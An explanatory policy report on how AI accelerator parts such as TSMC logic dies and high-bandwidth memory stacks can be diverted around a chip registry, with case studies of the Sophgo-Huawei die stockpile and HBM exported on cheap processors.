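# Diversion of AI accelerator dies, memory and boards before or after the finished chip is registered

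## How an AI accelerator is assembled and when a registry first records it

An AI accelerator is a processor for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from the chips that draw images in computer games, and developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of them. The United States restricts their export to China, and researchers and legislators have proposed a registry of them, similar to those that governments keep for cars and aircraft. No universal registry exists yet. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, neither exporters nor officials at the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country, which is the problem a registry would address.

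Nearly all discussion of such a registry assumes that it would record finished accelerators, which are assembled from parts that different companies make in different factories. Before assembly, somebody can ship, store, sell or lose each part separately. Some parts become separate again years later, when a unit breaks or its owner scraps it. Component-level diversion is the movement of such parts to an undeclared user, either before the accelerator is assembled or after it breaks or is scrapped.

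NVIDIA, the American company whose GPUs dominate the market, builds its Blackwell Ultra GPU from two large logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the logic dies do the computing. The HBM stacks sit right beside them so that data arrives fast enough for the computing. Each stack has twelve memory dies on top of a controller die, so the GPU contains 104 pieces of memory silicon and two pieces of logic. NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPU also has two large dies and eight stacks, but it moves the input and output circuits onto separate small dies, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm.

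Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, notes that people use "chip" for both a single die and the complete packaged device. A rule requiring registration of "chips" could therefore apply either once the die is made or only once the packaged device is complete.

### The logic dies

NVIDIA designs its dies, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them on a process called 4NP. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on round silicon wafers, which move through the factory in batches called lots. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make logic anywhere near this density at volume, and moving a design from one company's process to another's takes a good deal of rework, so a particular die usually has only one possible maker. China's leading foundry, SMIC, reaches about half the transistor density of the TSMC process that NVIDIA uses for Rubin, according to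 Epoch AI's figures.

The dies are close to the largest that the equipment can print. Epoch AI has modelled the cost of the B200, the earlier Blackwell GPU, which also has two dies made on the same process. It estimates that each die measures about 800 square millimetres and that a wafer costs $17,000. Roughly 65 dies of that size fit on a 12-inch wafer. Epoch AI estimates that between 40% and 70% of the dies work, most likely 60%, and at that rate a working die costs about $435.

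Wafer testing identifies the good dies. While the wafer is still whole, a machine presses fine probes onto each die and records the results by position on a map of the wafer. A saw or laser then separates the dies. The foundry may do this work itself or send the wafers to a specialist test company. The good dies then go either to packaging or into a die bank, a stockpile of finished dies that have not yet been packaged.

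A die on its own is useless as a computing device because it has no memory, power supply or connection to anything. Its value depends on who holds it. A stolen NVIDIA die would be awkward to use, since the thief would need a package designed around it and NVIDIA's cooperation in software. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that these GPUs load only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Neither problem arises if the diverter designed the die and had a foundry manufacture it under someone else's name, because the package design already exists and the firmware is the diverter's own.

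At this stage, a die is identified mainly by paperwork. The foundry's production records tie every die to a lot, a wafer and a position on the wafer. Some manufacturers also write that information into the silicon. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that the company programs during the device's first test. It holds the lot number, the wafer number and the die's horizontal and vertical coordinates. Texas Instruments' *DS90UB635-Q1* (2023), which covers another of its chips, suggests that customers keep the die numbers in a database and check them whenever a system powers up. Such a database is close to a die-level registry, though a customer runs it for its own purposes. The two documents are evidence that the technique is ordinary practice at one large manufacturer, but neither product is an AI accelerator, so they don't show what NVIDIA writes into its dies.

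### The memory stacks

Other companies make the memory while TSMC makes the logic. They etch ordinary memory dies, run tiny vertical connections through them, stack them over the controller die and test the result. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States account for 97% of HBM wafer production. It also reports that China's CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what the Korean firms first produced in 2016.

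HBM is now the most expensive component of an AI accelerator. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the cost to HBM and less than 15% to the logic dies. Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with the B200's 192, so at the same price per gigabyte (Epoch AI's central estimate is $15) its memory would cost about $4,300, or $540 a stack. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators combined rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic stayed at 13% or 14%.

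Unlike logic dies, HBM stacks are sold by memory makers to several competing accelerator designers, and their interface follows an industry standard. This matters for diversion because a stack made for one customer will generally work in another customer's design of the same generation. Older stacks may not suit newer chips. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend accelerators, held a large stockpile of older Samsung HBM that, according to Epoch AI, does not suit one of its newest chips and would instead go into an earlier model. Even so, a company with plenty of dies and too little memory will value eight more stacks at about the price of a whole accelerator. Epoch AI considers Huawei to be in this position, with memory as the binding constraint on its production.

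Public documents describe weaker identification for HBM stacks than for logic dies, though the manufacturer has its own lot records. A list of HBM features from Cadence, which sells chip-design software, includes an instruction that makes a stack return a device ID through its test port. The list does not make clear whether that ID is unique to each stack or only gives its type. Stacks could be registered individually by reading them electronically only if the ID is unique.

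### Packaging and final test

A packaging line combines the logic and memory in one package by mounting both on an interposer, a thin layer dense with copper wiring that connects them. It then attaches the assembly to a substrate with the contacts for a circuit board. TSMC does this work for NVIDIA under the name CoWoS. Outside companies that assemble and test packages, called OSATs in US rules or simply packaging houses, can do parts of the sequence. It is uncertain how many of them could produce a package as large as Blackwell's at volume.

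CoWoS packaging looks like an attractive step for a registrar to count chips because nearly every package coming off the line is an AI accelerator, whereas most wafers leaving a leading-edge fab hold parts for phones and computers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took more than nine-tenths of the world's CoWoS packaging and a similar share of spending on HBM, while their dies made up only about 12% of the most advanced logic output.

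Packaging is also the step at which many working dies and memory stacks drop out of the records. It fails fairly often. Epoch AI's cost model of the B200 uses a success rate between 65% and 95%, or about 5 to 54 failed packages for every 100 good ones. The model treats the dies and memory in a failed package as unrecoverable, which is sensible for estimating costs but doesn't establish what physically happens to them. A package rejected for a single bad connection may still contain two working dies and eight working memory stacks.

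A package that passes its final test is the first object in the sequence that works as an accelerator, and its price reflects this. Epoch AI gives a production cost of $6,400 and infers a gross margin of about 80%, which would make the selling price about $32,000.

An accelerator's identity also changes as it is made. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that the company fuses into each Blackwell GPU "at the time of manufacturing" and that software can never read out. The GPU uses the key to sign a report on itself, and a remote service checks the signature, so a distant customer can confirm that the hardware is genuine. The key is the best identifier available to a registry because it is part of the silicon, and nobody can copy it onto another device by printing a label.

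The phrase "at the time of manufacturing" does not specify a step. Every good die has a cryptographic identity before packaging if NVIDIA writes the key at wafer test, but not if it writes the key at final test. For the switch trays that connect GPUs in a rack, NVIDIA specifies that a certificate authority at each manufacturing facility issues the device's identity certificate, under a root authority that NVIDIA controls. If GPUs follow a similar pattern, NVIDIA already has a list, divided by factory, of every device it has given an identity, and a registry could start from that list.

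### Module, server board and rack

No one spends money on the parts around the package until it has passed testing. An assembler then mounts it on a small board with its power supply to make an accelerator module, which is ready to go into a server. From this stage on, the work requires skills in high-end electronics assembly, which many more companies have. *Nvidia's Christmas Present* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) lists Wistron and FII, a Foxconn company, in the supply chain for the GB300, the version of Blackwell Ultra that NVIDIA pairs with its own central processor.

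Modules reach customers in two main arrangements. In the HGX B300, eight GPUs share one large server board. In the GB300 NVL72, two GPUs and a central processor form a unit that NVIDIA calls a superchip, and 36 superchips fill a liquid-cooled rack. Each rack has 72 GPUs, which contain 144 logic dies and 576 memory stacks. Modules and a compatible server board are of little use without each other, but a buyer who has one can often find the other.

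By this stage, a technician can query the management controller of an HGX server for the board's serial number, part number and production date, and for the serial number of every GPU installed on it, as NVIDIA's *Locating GPU Serial Number* (2023) shows. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the company's standard command-line tool can identify a GPU by its number in the driver's list, its position on the server's internal bus, its board's serial number, or a universally unique identifier (UUID). The order of the driver's list can change, and a bus position would apply to any GPU later installed in the same slot. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* tells repair staff to match a faulty card by serial number or UUID before replacing it, and recommends the serial number because it is easier to search for.

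### What a unit-level registry would record

A unit-level registry records the identity, owner and location of each finished accelerator, starting when the unit is complete. Bills and treaty proposals differ on when a unit counts as complete. Given the steps above, the two plausible moments are the final test of the package and the shipment of the module with its serial number.

| Step | Who does it for Blackwell Ultra | Identity available | Role in a unit-level registry |
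|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Lot and wafer numbers in the foundry's records | None |
| Wafer test and cutting | TSMC or a test company | Position on the wafer; on some makers' chips, a number in the die itself | None |
| Memory stacking | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Maker's lot records; a device ID at the test port | None |
| Packaging and final test | TSMC, possibly with packaging houses | Signing key in the silicon, by this step at the latest | Earliest possible entry |
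| Module assembly | Contract manufacturers | Module serial number | Likeliest entry |
| Server board and rack | Contract manufacturers and server makers | Board and chassis serial numbers, with a list of the GPUs installed | Updates to owner and location |

Of these identifiers, a registry would almost certainly use the module's serial number, since it already appears in shipping and warranty paperwork and a person can read it off a label. But that number belongs to the board, so moving the package to a different board separates the accelerator from its registered number. The signing key stays with the silicon, but the GPU has to be running to sign anything. An inspector therefore cannot use the key to confirm that a box of dead modules contains the units on the owner's list, and dead modules are the ones an owner will ask to have removed from the registry. A careful registry would record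 both identifiers in one entry and require an explanation for any change in the pairing.

Neither identifier covers the memory. The eight memory stacks make up most of the production cost, but the registry would record them only implicitly, as part of a listed module.

### Two forms of component-level diversion

In the first form of diversion, parts never reach registration. Dies go from the foundry to a customer misdescribed in the paperwork, HBM goes to a buyer with no declared use for it, or rejects leave the packaging line without being destroyed. The registry remains accurate because every unit on it exists and is where its owner says. Accelerators made from the missing parts run elsewhere. Huawei's Ascend 910C is the standard example. Epoch AI reports that a teardown found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix inside it. Diverting these parts would not have made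 a complete list of NVIDIA's finished GPUs inaccurate.

The second form begins with units that are already registered. Someone takes the memory or the package out of a registered module, or an owner reports a unit broken, obtains a write-off (its removal from the registry) and sells what still works. In this form the registry becomes wrong, because it either lists a module that is now an empty board or has closed the entry for silicon that is still in use.

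An inspector can in principle uncover the second form by visiting the owner and opening the servers. In the first form there is no unit to visit, so the only check is to compare the parts that factories produced with the parts in registered units, declared stocks and declared losses. Nuclear inspectors call this a material balance. Epoch AI does something similar from outside, converting estimates of chip production into the wafers, packaging and memory required, with allowances for manufacturing delays and unsold inventory. Uncertainty about yields limits how precise an outsider's estimate can be. If between 40% and 70% of the dies on a Blackwell wafer are good, then one wafer yields from 26 to about 45 usable dies, and enough logic dies for nearly ten accelerators could be diverted from each wafer while the count stayed within the plausible range. The foundry knows the true number because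 it has the test map. A material balance for dies would therefore require access to the foundry's records, or someone to register the dies as they come off the wafer.

Moving registration upstream in this way would make the registry much larger. Epoch AI's cost model assumes between 4.5 and 5 million Blackwell units. At two dies and eight memory stacks each, a registry of 5 million modules would become one of 10 million dies and 40 million stacks, most of which would pass through the supply chain without incident. Whether the larger registry is worthwhile depends on where parts have gone missing and what a list of finished units would have contained at the time.

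## The TSMC dies that reached Huawei through an intermediary

In the best-documented diversion of accelerator parts, TSMC made millions of large AI dies in 2023 and 2024 that ended up with Huawei, a company it could not legally supply. Huawei apparently got them through orders placed by Sophgo, a Chinese design firm.

In 2020 the US Commerce Department tightened Huawei's entry on its Entity List and cut Huawei off from TSMC. Exporters may supply organisations on the list only under licence. BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that US rules reach TSMC's factories in Taiwan because their equipment contains American technology. The rules also forbid TSMC to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a licence. TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 until the cut-off, and it maintains that it has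 supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020.

Sophgo had its own business designing AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, which also reports apparent links to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining hardware. Epoch AI nevertheless calls Sophgo a shell company and estimates that it bought roughly $500 million of wafers made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. The label matters for enforcement because, unlike a shell company, a firm with real products gives a foundry a plausible reason to accept its order.

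### Discovery and aftermath

The dies came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles chips to study how they are made, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and matched its main die to a TSMC process called N7HPC. The packaging resembled TSMC's CoWoS, but according to heise online the analysts suspected a Chinese copy, so TSMC had probably made only the die, and someone in China had joined it to the memory.

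TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and opened an investigation. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC states that in October it notified the US and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted company might have obtained one type of chip it had made for a customer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending chips to China that were 7 nanometres or below and could be used for AI work. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List and announced a new rule for foundries and their customers.

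The evidence that Huawei received the dies is stronger than the evidence about who passed them on. TechInsights found the silicon inside Huawei's product, and an unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had reached Huawei, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The link to Sophgo rests on the US listing and on anonymous sources who told Reuters that the die Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the 910B. CSIS writes of Huawei "shell companies" in the plural and doesn't say how many there were.

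A year later, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in a teardown of the newer Ascend 910C, which combines two of them in one package. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had since stopped. Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025 therefore contained dies that had left the foundry before the halt.

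The finding also undercut an objection to CSIS's account. In March 2025, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* (Tom's Hardware) had argued that the 910C contained a single compute die, made by SMIC, and had nothing to do with TSMC. The teardown refutes that as a general claim, but it can't show what share of 910Cs contain TSMC dies, and SMIC was also making dies for the Ascend line.

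### The reported billion-dollar penalty

Notebookcheck and SamMobile (2025), in their accounts of the 910C teardown, state that the US fined TSMC $1 billion. They probably misreported a possible penalty as an actual one. In April 2025, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle it. The Commerce Department had taken no public action at that point. It typically begins such action by sending a "proposed charging letter" that sets out the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond.

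A later announcement in another case makes it very unlikely that TSMC was fined $1 billion before February 2026. On 11 February, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, announced a penalty of about $252 million against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, and called it the second-highest it had ever imposed. The disk-drive maker Seagate had agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for supplying Huawei, so a $1 billion fine on TSMC would have made the Applied Materials penalty the third-highest. There seems to be no public record of whether or how the TSMC investigation ended.

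The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so the $1 billion penalty under discussion would imply sales of at least $500 million. Epoch AI gives the same figure for Sophgo's purchases, but the two figures may not be independent, since Epoch AI could have derived its figure from the penalty.

### How many dies Huawei received

Published counts of the dies range from more than 2 million to nearly 3 million. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, a claim CSIS qualifies with "if true". Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching the design Sophgo ordered and that they had likely gone to Huawei. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the number above 2.9 million and refer to their earlier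 work for the details. CSIS and Reuters give no calculation for their figures.

A 910C needs two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging.

| Account | Dies | Basis | 910C packages before losses | After 25% packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | More than 2 million | Unnamed government officials | 1 million | 750,000 |
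| Patel and colleagues | More than 2.9 million | The firm's own data | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |
| Heim, in BusinessWorld | Nearly 3 million | Chips matching Sophgo's design | Nearly 1.5 million | About 1.1 million |

Epoch AI assumes that 80% survive, which would raise the middle row to 1.16 million. Notebookcheck refers to dies for "nearly three million Ascend chips", a figure that would be right only if every die went into a 910B, which uses one die per chip.

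The counts of "more than 2 million" and 2.9 million dies are consistent, because the first is a minimum. CSIS estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer, so 2 million dies would take at least 25,000 wafers and 2.9 million would take at least 36,250. If Sophgo spent $500 million, it paid at most $20,000 a wafer for 2 million dies or $13,800 for 2.9 million. The actual price would be lower in both cases, because some dies were faulty and more wafers were needed to make up for them. Both prices are plausible compared with the $17,000 that Epoch AI estimates for a wafer on Blackwell's newer process, so the amount spent doesn't show which count is closer to the true number.

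Huawei's output is a slightly better guide to how many TSMC dies it received. Patel and colleagues estimate that the company shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those units would contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 units were 910Cs. If a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have used between 2.6 and 3.0 million. With 2.9 million TSMC dies and some from SMIC, it would have had stock left at the end of 2025, which is consistent with Patel and colleagues' expectation that the TSMC dies would last until about the middle of 2026. With barely 2 million, it would have needed at least 600,000 good dies from SMIC while SMIC was struggling to start production. The larger count fits better, but it comes from the same firm as the output figures.

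### What the die bank was worth

Patel and colleagues call Huawei's stock a die bank and credit it with carrying Ascend production through 2024 and 2025. The stock was valuable because SMIC could make working Ascend dies only slowly at the time. CSIS reports that SMIC was producing 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, and that only about 16 of the 80 Ascend dies on a wafer, or 20%, were fully functional. At that rate, 2.9 million good dies would take about 181,000 wafers, which is nine months of SMIC's entire 7-nanometre output and would leave none for Huawei's phones. If SMIC gave Ascend a quarter of its capacity, the same dies would take three years. The Financial Times reported a yield of about 40%, which would halve these times, but CSIS's sources dispute that figure.

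A die bank also takes up little space. Each die measures about 666 square millimetres, so 2.9 million of them laid edge to edge would cover some 1,900 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Stored dies need no power or cooling, unlike accelerators running in a data centre, and Huawei could package them whenever it had the memory, which it was also stockpiling. The halt in October 2024 stopped new deliveries but did not affect the dies Huawei already had. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's foreign stockpile runs out during 2026.

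A registry of finished units does not include dies that are still waiting to be packaged. A die that TSMC made in 2024 and Huawei packaged in 2026 would first appear as a 2026 accelerator. Anyone using the registry to estimate how much computing power a country could soon deploy would have missed logic dies for up to 1.45 million packages, which needed only memory and a packaging line.

### What a universal registry would have shown

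If every country had required registration of finished accelerators in 2023, TSMC would have had nothing to register because it sold no finished accelerators to Sophgo. Sophgo would also have had nothing to register if it passed the dies on unpackaged. The duty would have fallen on whoever completed the 910B, either Huawei or a packaging house working for it.

In the ordinary smuggling of finished GPUs, the manufacturer registers each unit before it reaches anyone with a reason to hide it, so an inspector can follow up the entry if the unit goes missing. Here, Huawei, the diverting party, would have been responsible for making the first entry. If it had registered nothing, an inspector would have had no earlier entry to check against.

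Even honest registration might not have exposed the TSMC dies. Huawei would have listed about half a million accelerators for 2024, with serial numbers, owners and locations, but a typical entry would not have identified who made the dies. An analyst could have checked whether SMIC was able to make that many. On CSIS's figures for yield and packaging losses, SMIC could have done so with between 18% and 26% of its 7-nanometre capacity. The total would have looked high, but not impossible, to someone who knew how little of that capacity SMIC was giving to Ascend.

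If registry entries had to name the source of each die, Huawei would have had to admit that the dies came from TSMC or lie about it. Inspectors could easily have caught the lie by tearing down a sample, which is how the TSMC origin was discovered anyway. But they would have needed access to Huawei's accelerators, and the dies would already have been in use by the time they looked.

### Records that could have exposed the diversion earlier

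TSMC had better evidence before Huawei assembled any 910Bs from these dies, starting with the customer's identity. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that the die had tens of billions of transistors, which made it hard and expensive to develop, yet the order came from a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. A reviewer could reasonably have asked who had paid for the design and which product it was for.

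TSMC has since shown that a foundry can act on such suspicions without waiting for a teardown. Early in 2025 it ended its relationship with PowerAIR, a Singapore-based company, after an internal investigation raised concerns about export-control violations. But identity checks have limits. Sophgo's connection to Bitmain may have looked reassuring, because Bitmain depended on TSMC's advanced processes and had a lot to lose by deceiving it. TSMC also made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, too many to investigate every order closely. Patel and colleagues say they believe Huawei was still getting server processors and networking chips from TSMC through shell companies in September 2025.

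TSMC could have learned more from the design files. A foundry needs the complete layout of a die to manufacture it, and Heim argues that this design was so plainly meant for AI that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. Tom's Hardware takes the opposite view, that a foundry can't determine a design's original developer, purpose or final user. TSMC's annual report claims only that the company's position in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the "downstream use or user" of its chips. That is surely true, but it doesn't answer Heim's argument, because TSMC didn't need to know that Huawei was the final user to see that a Chinese customer was ordering a very large AI die.

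TSMC had also made the original Ascend 910 until 2020, so it had a layout to compare with Sophgo's. Tom's Hardware claimed that the Sophgo die was the original 910's compute die. The two were made on different variants of the 7-nanometre process, so a search for similar structures might have found a match, though a search for identical files probably would not have. Confidentiality terms could prevent a foundry from comparing different customers' layouts unless a regulator required it.

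Die counts would have tested Sophgo's account after the order went through. TSMC knew how many wafers it had shipped. If Sophgo had been required to declare where it packaged the dies and which products it sold them in, someone could have drawn up a material balance a few months later, comparing the dies shipped with the dies accounted for. Millions of large AI dies should have produced a visible line of Sophgo accelerators, with customers and serial numbers. A registry of finished units would have shown whether those accelerators existed.

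The comparison alone wouldn't have been conclusive, because Sophgo could have answered that the dies were in storage awaiting memory, which is an ordinary reason to keep a die bank. An inspector would then have had to visit the store and count them. A short count would have shown that dies were missing, but not that Huawei had them.

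## Restricted memory exported attached to weak processors

The TSMC dies that Huawei stockpiled needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to work as accelerators, and China made very little of it. Until the end of 2024, most Chinese companies could buy HBM from South Korea without a US licence. The United States then restricted sales of HBM stacks to China but did not restrict memory already packaged with a processor. Analysts and reporters have since described companies that export HBM attached to cheap processors so that workshops in China can remove it.

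### What the December 2024 rule covers

The US Commerce Department announced the restriction on 2 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) adds HBM to the list of controlled chips if its "memory bandwidth density" is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This is the rate at which the memory moves data divided by the area it covers, so a stack of 100 square millimetres is controlled if it moves data at above 200 gigabytes per second. BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers switch to more, smaller stacks. It said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

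Patel and colleagues describe the rule as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E, an improved version of second-generation HBM. That reading conflicts with BIS's statement, because SemiAnalysis itself reports that Samsung's HBM2E was still on sale in 2025. The difference matters because the first alleged case of evasion involved HBM2E.

An exporter needs a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any other destination under a US arms embargo. By default, BIS refuses the licence if the recipient is headquartered in one of those places and approves it if the recipient is, for example, a European company with a site in China. The rule applies to Samsung and SK Hynix, as it does to TSMC, because they use American equipment, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Sales elsewhere are much less restricted. For example, a packaging company in Taiwan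 can receive HBM without a licence unless the seller knows that the memory is for a company headquartered in China.

A technical note excludes a package containing both HBM and logic from the HBM category if its "dominant function" is processing. BIS then assesses the package as a processor, using its total processing performance (a score for the speed of its arithmetic) and that score divided by the area of its logic dies. The controls on AI chips don't cover a slow enough processor, however much memory comes with it. BIS explained that it was concerned about HBM exported on its own, and that once the memory was built into a larger product, the controls on that product were sufficient.

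BIS anticipated a crude disguise, so HBM fixed to a logic die that serves only as the memory's control interface still counts as HBM. But the note doesn't specify how much processing a chip must do before processing becomes its dominant function.

### License Exception HBM

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* also covers companies that have slower memory packaged in China. The memory's bandwidth density must be below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. Sales to distributors don't qualify, and neither does packaging at a Chinese plant that also makes advanced chips.

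The remaining conditions depend on who runs the packaging site. An American or allied company must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the product to the designer. Any other company must return the finished packages to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number shipped. If the two differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before releasing the packages or sending more memory. If it can't, it has 60 days to report to BIS. The finished packages must also stay below the performance thresholds for AI chips. A temporary general licence, valid for HBM until 31 December 2026, allows some exceptions at American and allied sites.

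The count is a small material balance, and it shows that BIS considered stack-by-stack accounting practical. Its tolerance is fairly generous. A company that shipped 100,000 stacks could lose 1,000 without being flagged, enough for 125 Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. BIS expected the exception to produce about ten notifications a year. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a notice to US exporters, gave these shipments their own code in export filings, so officials can at least separate them from other exports.

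### The stockpile before enforcement

Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they expected new US curbs. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*, they began buying early in 2024, and China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of that year. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024) is a Reuters report on the same buying. The two articles probably draw on the same unnamed sources, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

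The rule took effect the day it was announced, but exporters did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates and 11.4 million in all. Other suppliers and shipping methods bring the estimated total to 13 million. Each Ascend 910C package uses about eight stacks, so that is enough for 1.6 million packages, slightly more than the TSMC dies could have supplied.

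These figures come from one analyst firm, and the 7 million is the hardest to accept because it would mean shipping about 240,000 stacks a day for 29 days. The same passage in the SemiAnalysis report also places Samsung's rush in "that one quarter", a more believable period for so many stacks. The 13 million total doesn't depend on which period is correct.

Most of this trade was apparently lawful at the first sale because no general control on HBM was in force yet. Huawei, however, was already on the Entity List. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung sold to Chinese customers who passed the memory on to Huawei. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Like the banked dies, the loose stacks would not have appeared in a registry of finished units.

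### The allegation about CoAsia, Faraday and SPIL

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) alleged that restricted memory was still reaching China. According to the paper, CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was shipping HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms. It said Faraday had the packaging house SPIL package the memory with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, then shipped the packages to China, where companies could recover the memory.

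The main public evidence was CoAsia's revenue, which rose sharply after the control came into force. By September, revenue had returned to normal, so SemiAnalysis believed the trade had stopped. It credited its own disclosures, made privately in late January and publicly later. Higher revenue is evidence that a distributor sold more, but not of what happened to the memory afterwards. The analysts wrote that they "think" the packages were deliberately made easy to take apart.

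Faraday denied breaching export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that nobody could recover HBM from a package in the way alleged, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. The article includes no reply from the other two companies, CoAsia and SPIL. SemiAnalysis is the only source for the allegation.

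SemiAnalysis also changed its description of the processor, and the difference affects whether the exports were legal. In April it described a cheap logic die and said the shipments were "technically allowed". In September it called the packages "non-functional chips". Under the dominant-function test, an exporter could argue that the main function of a package with a working processor, even a cheap one, is processing. That argument fails if the chip does no processing, so the package would still have counted as HBM and needed a licence.

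### HBM3E at about $4,000 a stack

On 2 November 2026 The Information, an American technology news site, reported a similar trade in HBM3E, the much faster memory that NVIDIA uses in its H200 GPU. Its central source is a smuggler who owns a chip design company. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, the company's processors are slow enough to fall outside US and South Korean controls. TechRadar adds that no data centre would buy them and that they exist to give the company a reason to order HBM in volume. Packaging houses outside China join the memory to the processors, and the packages are exported as ordinary server chips. Workshops in China then remove the memory stacks, many of which break in the process, and throw the processors away.

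BIS judges a package as a processor only if processing is its dominant function, a condition Tom's Hardware leaves out when it writes that the rules look only at the processor's performance. TechRadar points out that this condition is hard to meet for a package whose value is almost all in the memory. The reported exports may therefore have been illegal from the start, in which case the weakness lies in enforcement as much as in the wording of the rules.

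The price comes from one unnamed broker in Shenzhen, who said a stack had cost several hundred dollars a year earlier and now cost about $4,000. At that price, an accelerator with six to eight stacks would need $24,000 to $32,000 of memory. TechRadar notes that The Information gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. SK Hynix responded that it complies with US and South Korean export controls. Samsung had not commented directly.

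A September 2026 Reuters report, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, gives some support to the broker's figure of $4,000 a stack. Three other unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers had come to rely on grey-market HBM since the 2024 control and typically paid several times the price outside China. Epoch AI's figures put a 36-gigabyte stack at about $540. DigiTimes reports that Samsung and SK Hynix raised HBM3E prices by nearly 20% for 2026, which would bring the stack to about $650, so $4,000 is roughly six times the ordinary price. At that ratio, a smuggler could recover the cost of the memory even if only one stack in six survived, though he would also have to pay for processors, packaging and transport.

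Judging by accelerator prices, Chinese chipmakers do not pay $4,000 a stack for all their memory. Reuters' sources put the Ascend 910C board at just over 110,000 yuan, or about $16,000. Eight stacks at the broker's price would cost twice that, so Huawei must be using cheaper memory in the 910C, most likely older stacks from the stockpile. Huawei's newer 950DT sells for more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000. Huawei could be paying the broker's price for that chip's memory, but this would leave little for anything else. The broker's price is probably what a desperate buyer pays for the last few stacks rather than an industry average.

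Huawei told some customers to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to a report by The Information relayed by the South Korean broadcaster SBS News. A forthcoming accelerator, the 960DT, would largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. If the report is accurate, Huawei's purchasing records would not show where the customers' memory came from, and a registrar would have to ask the customers.

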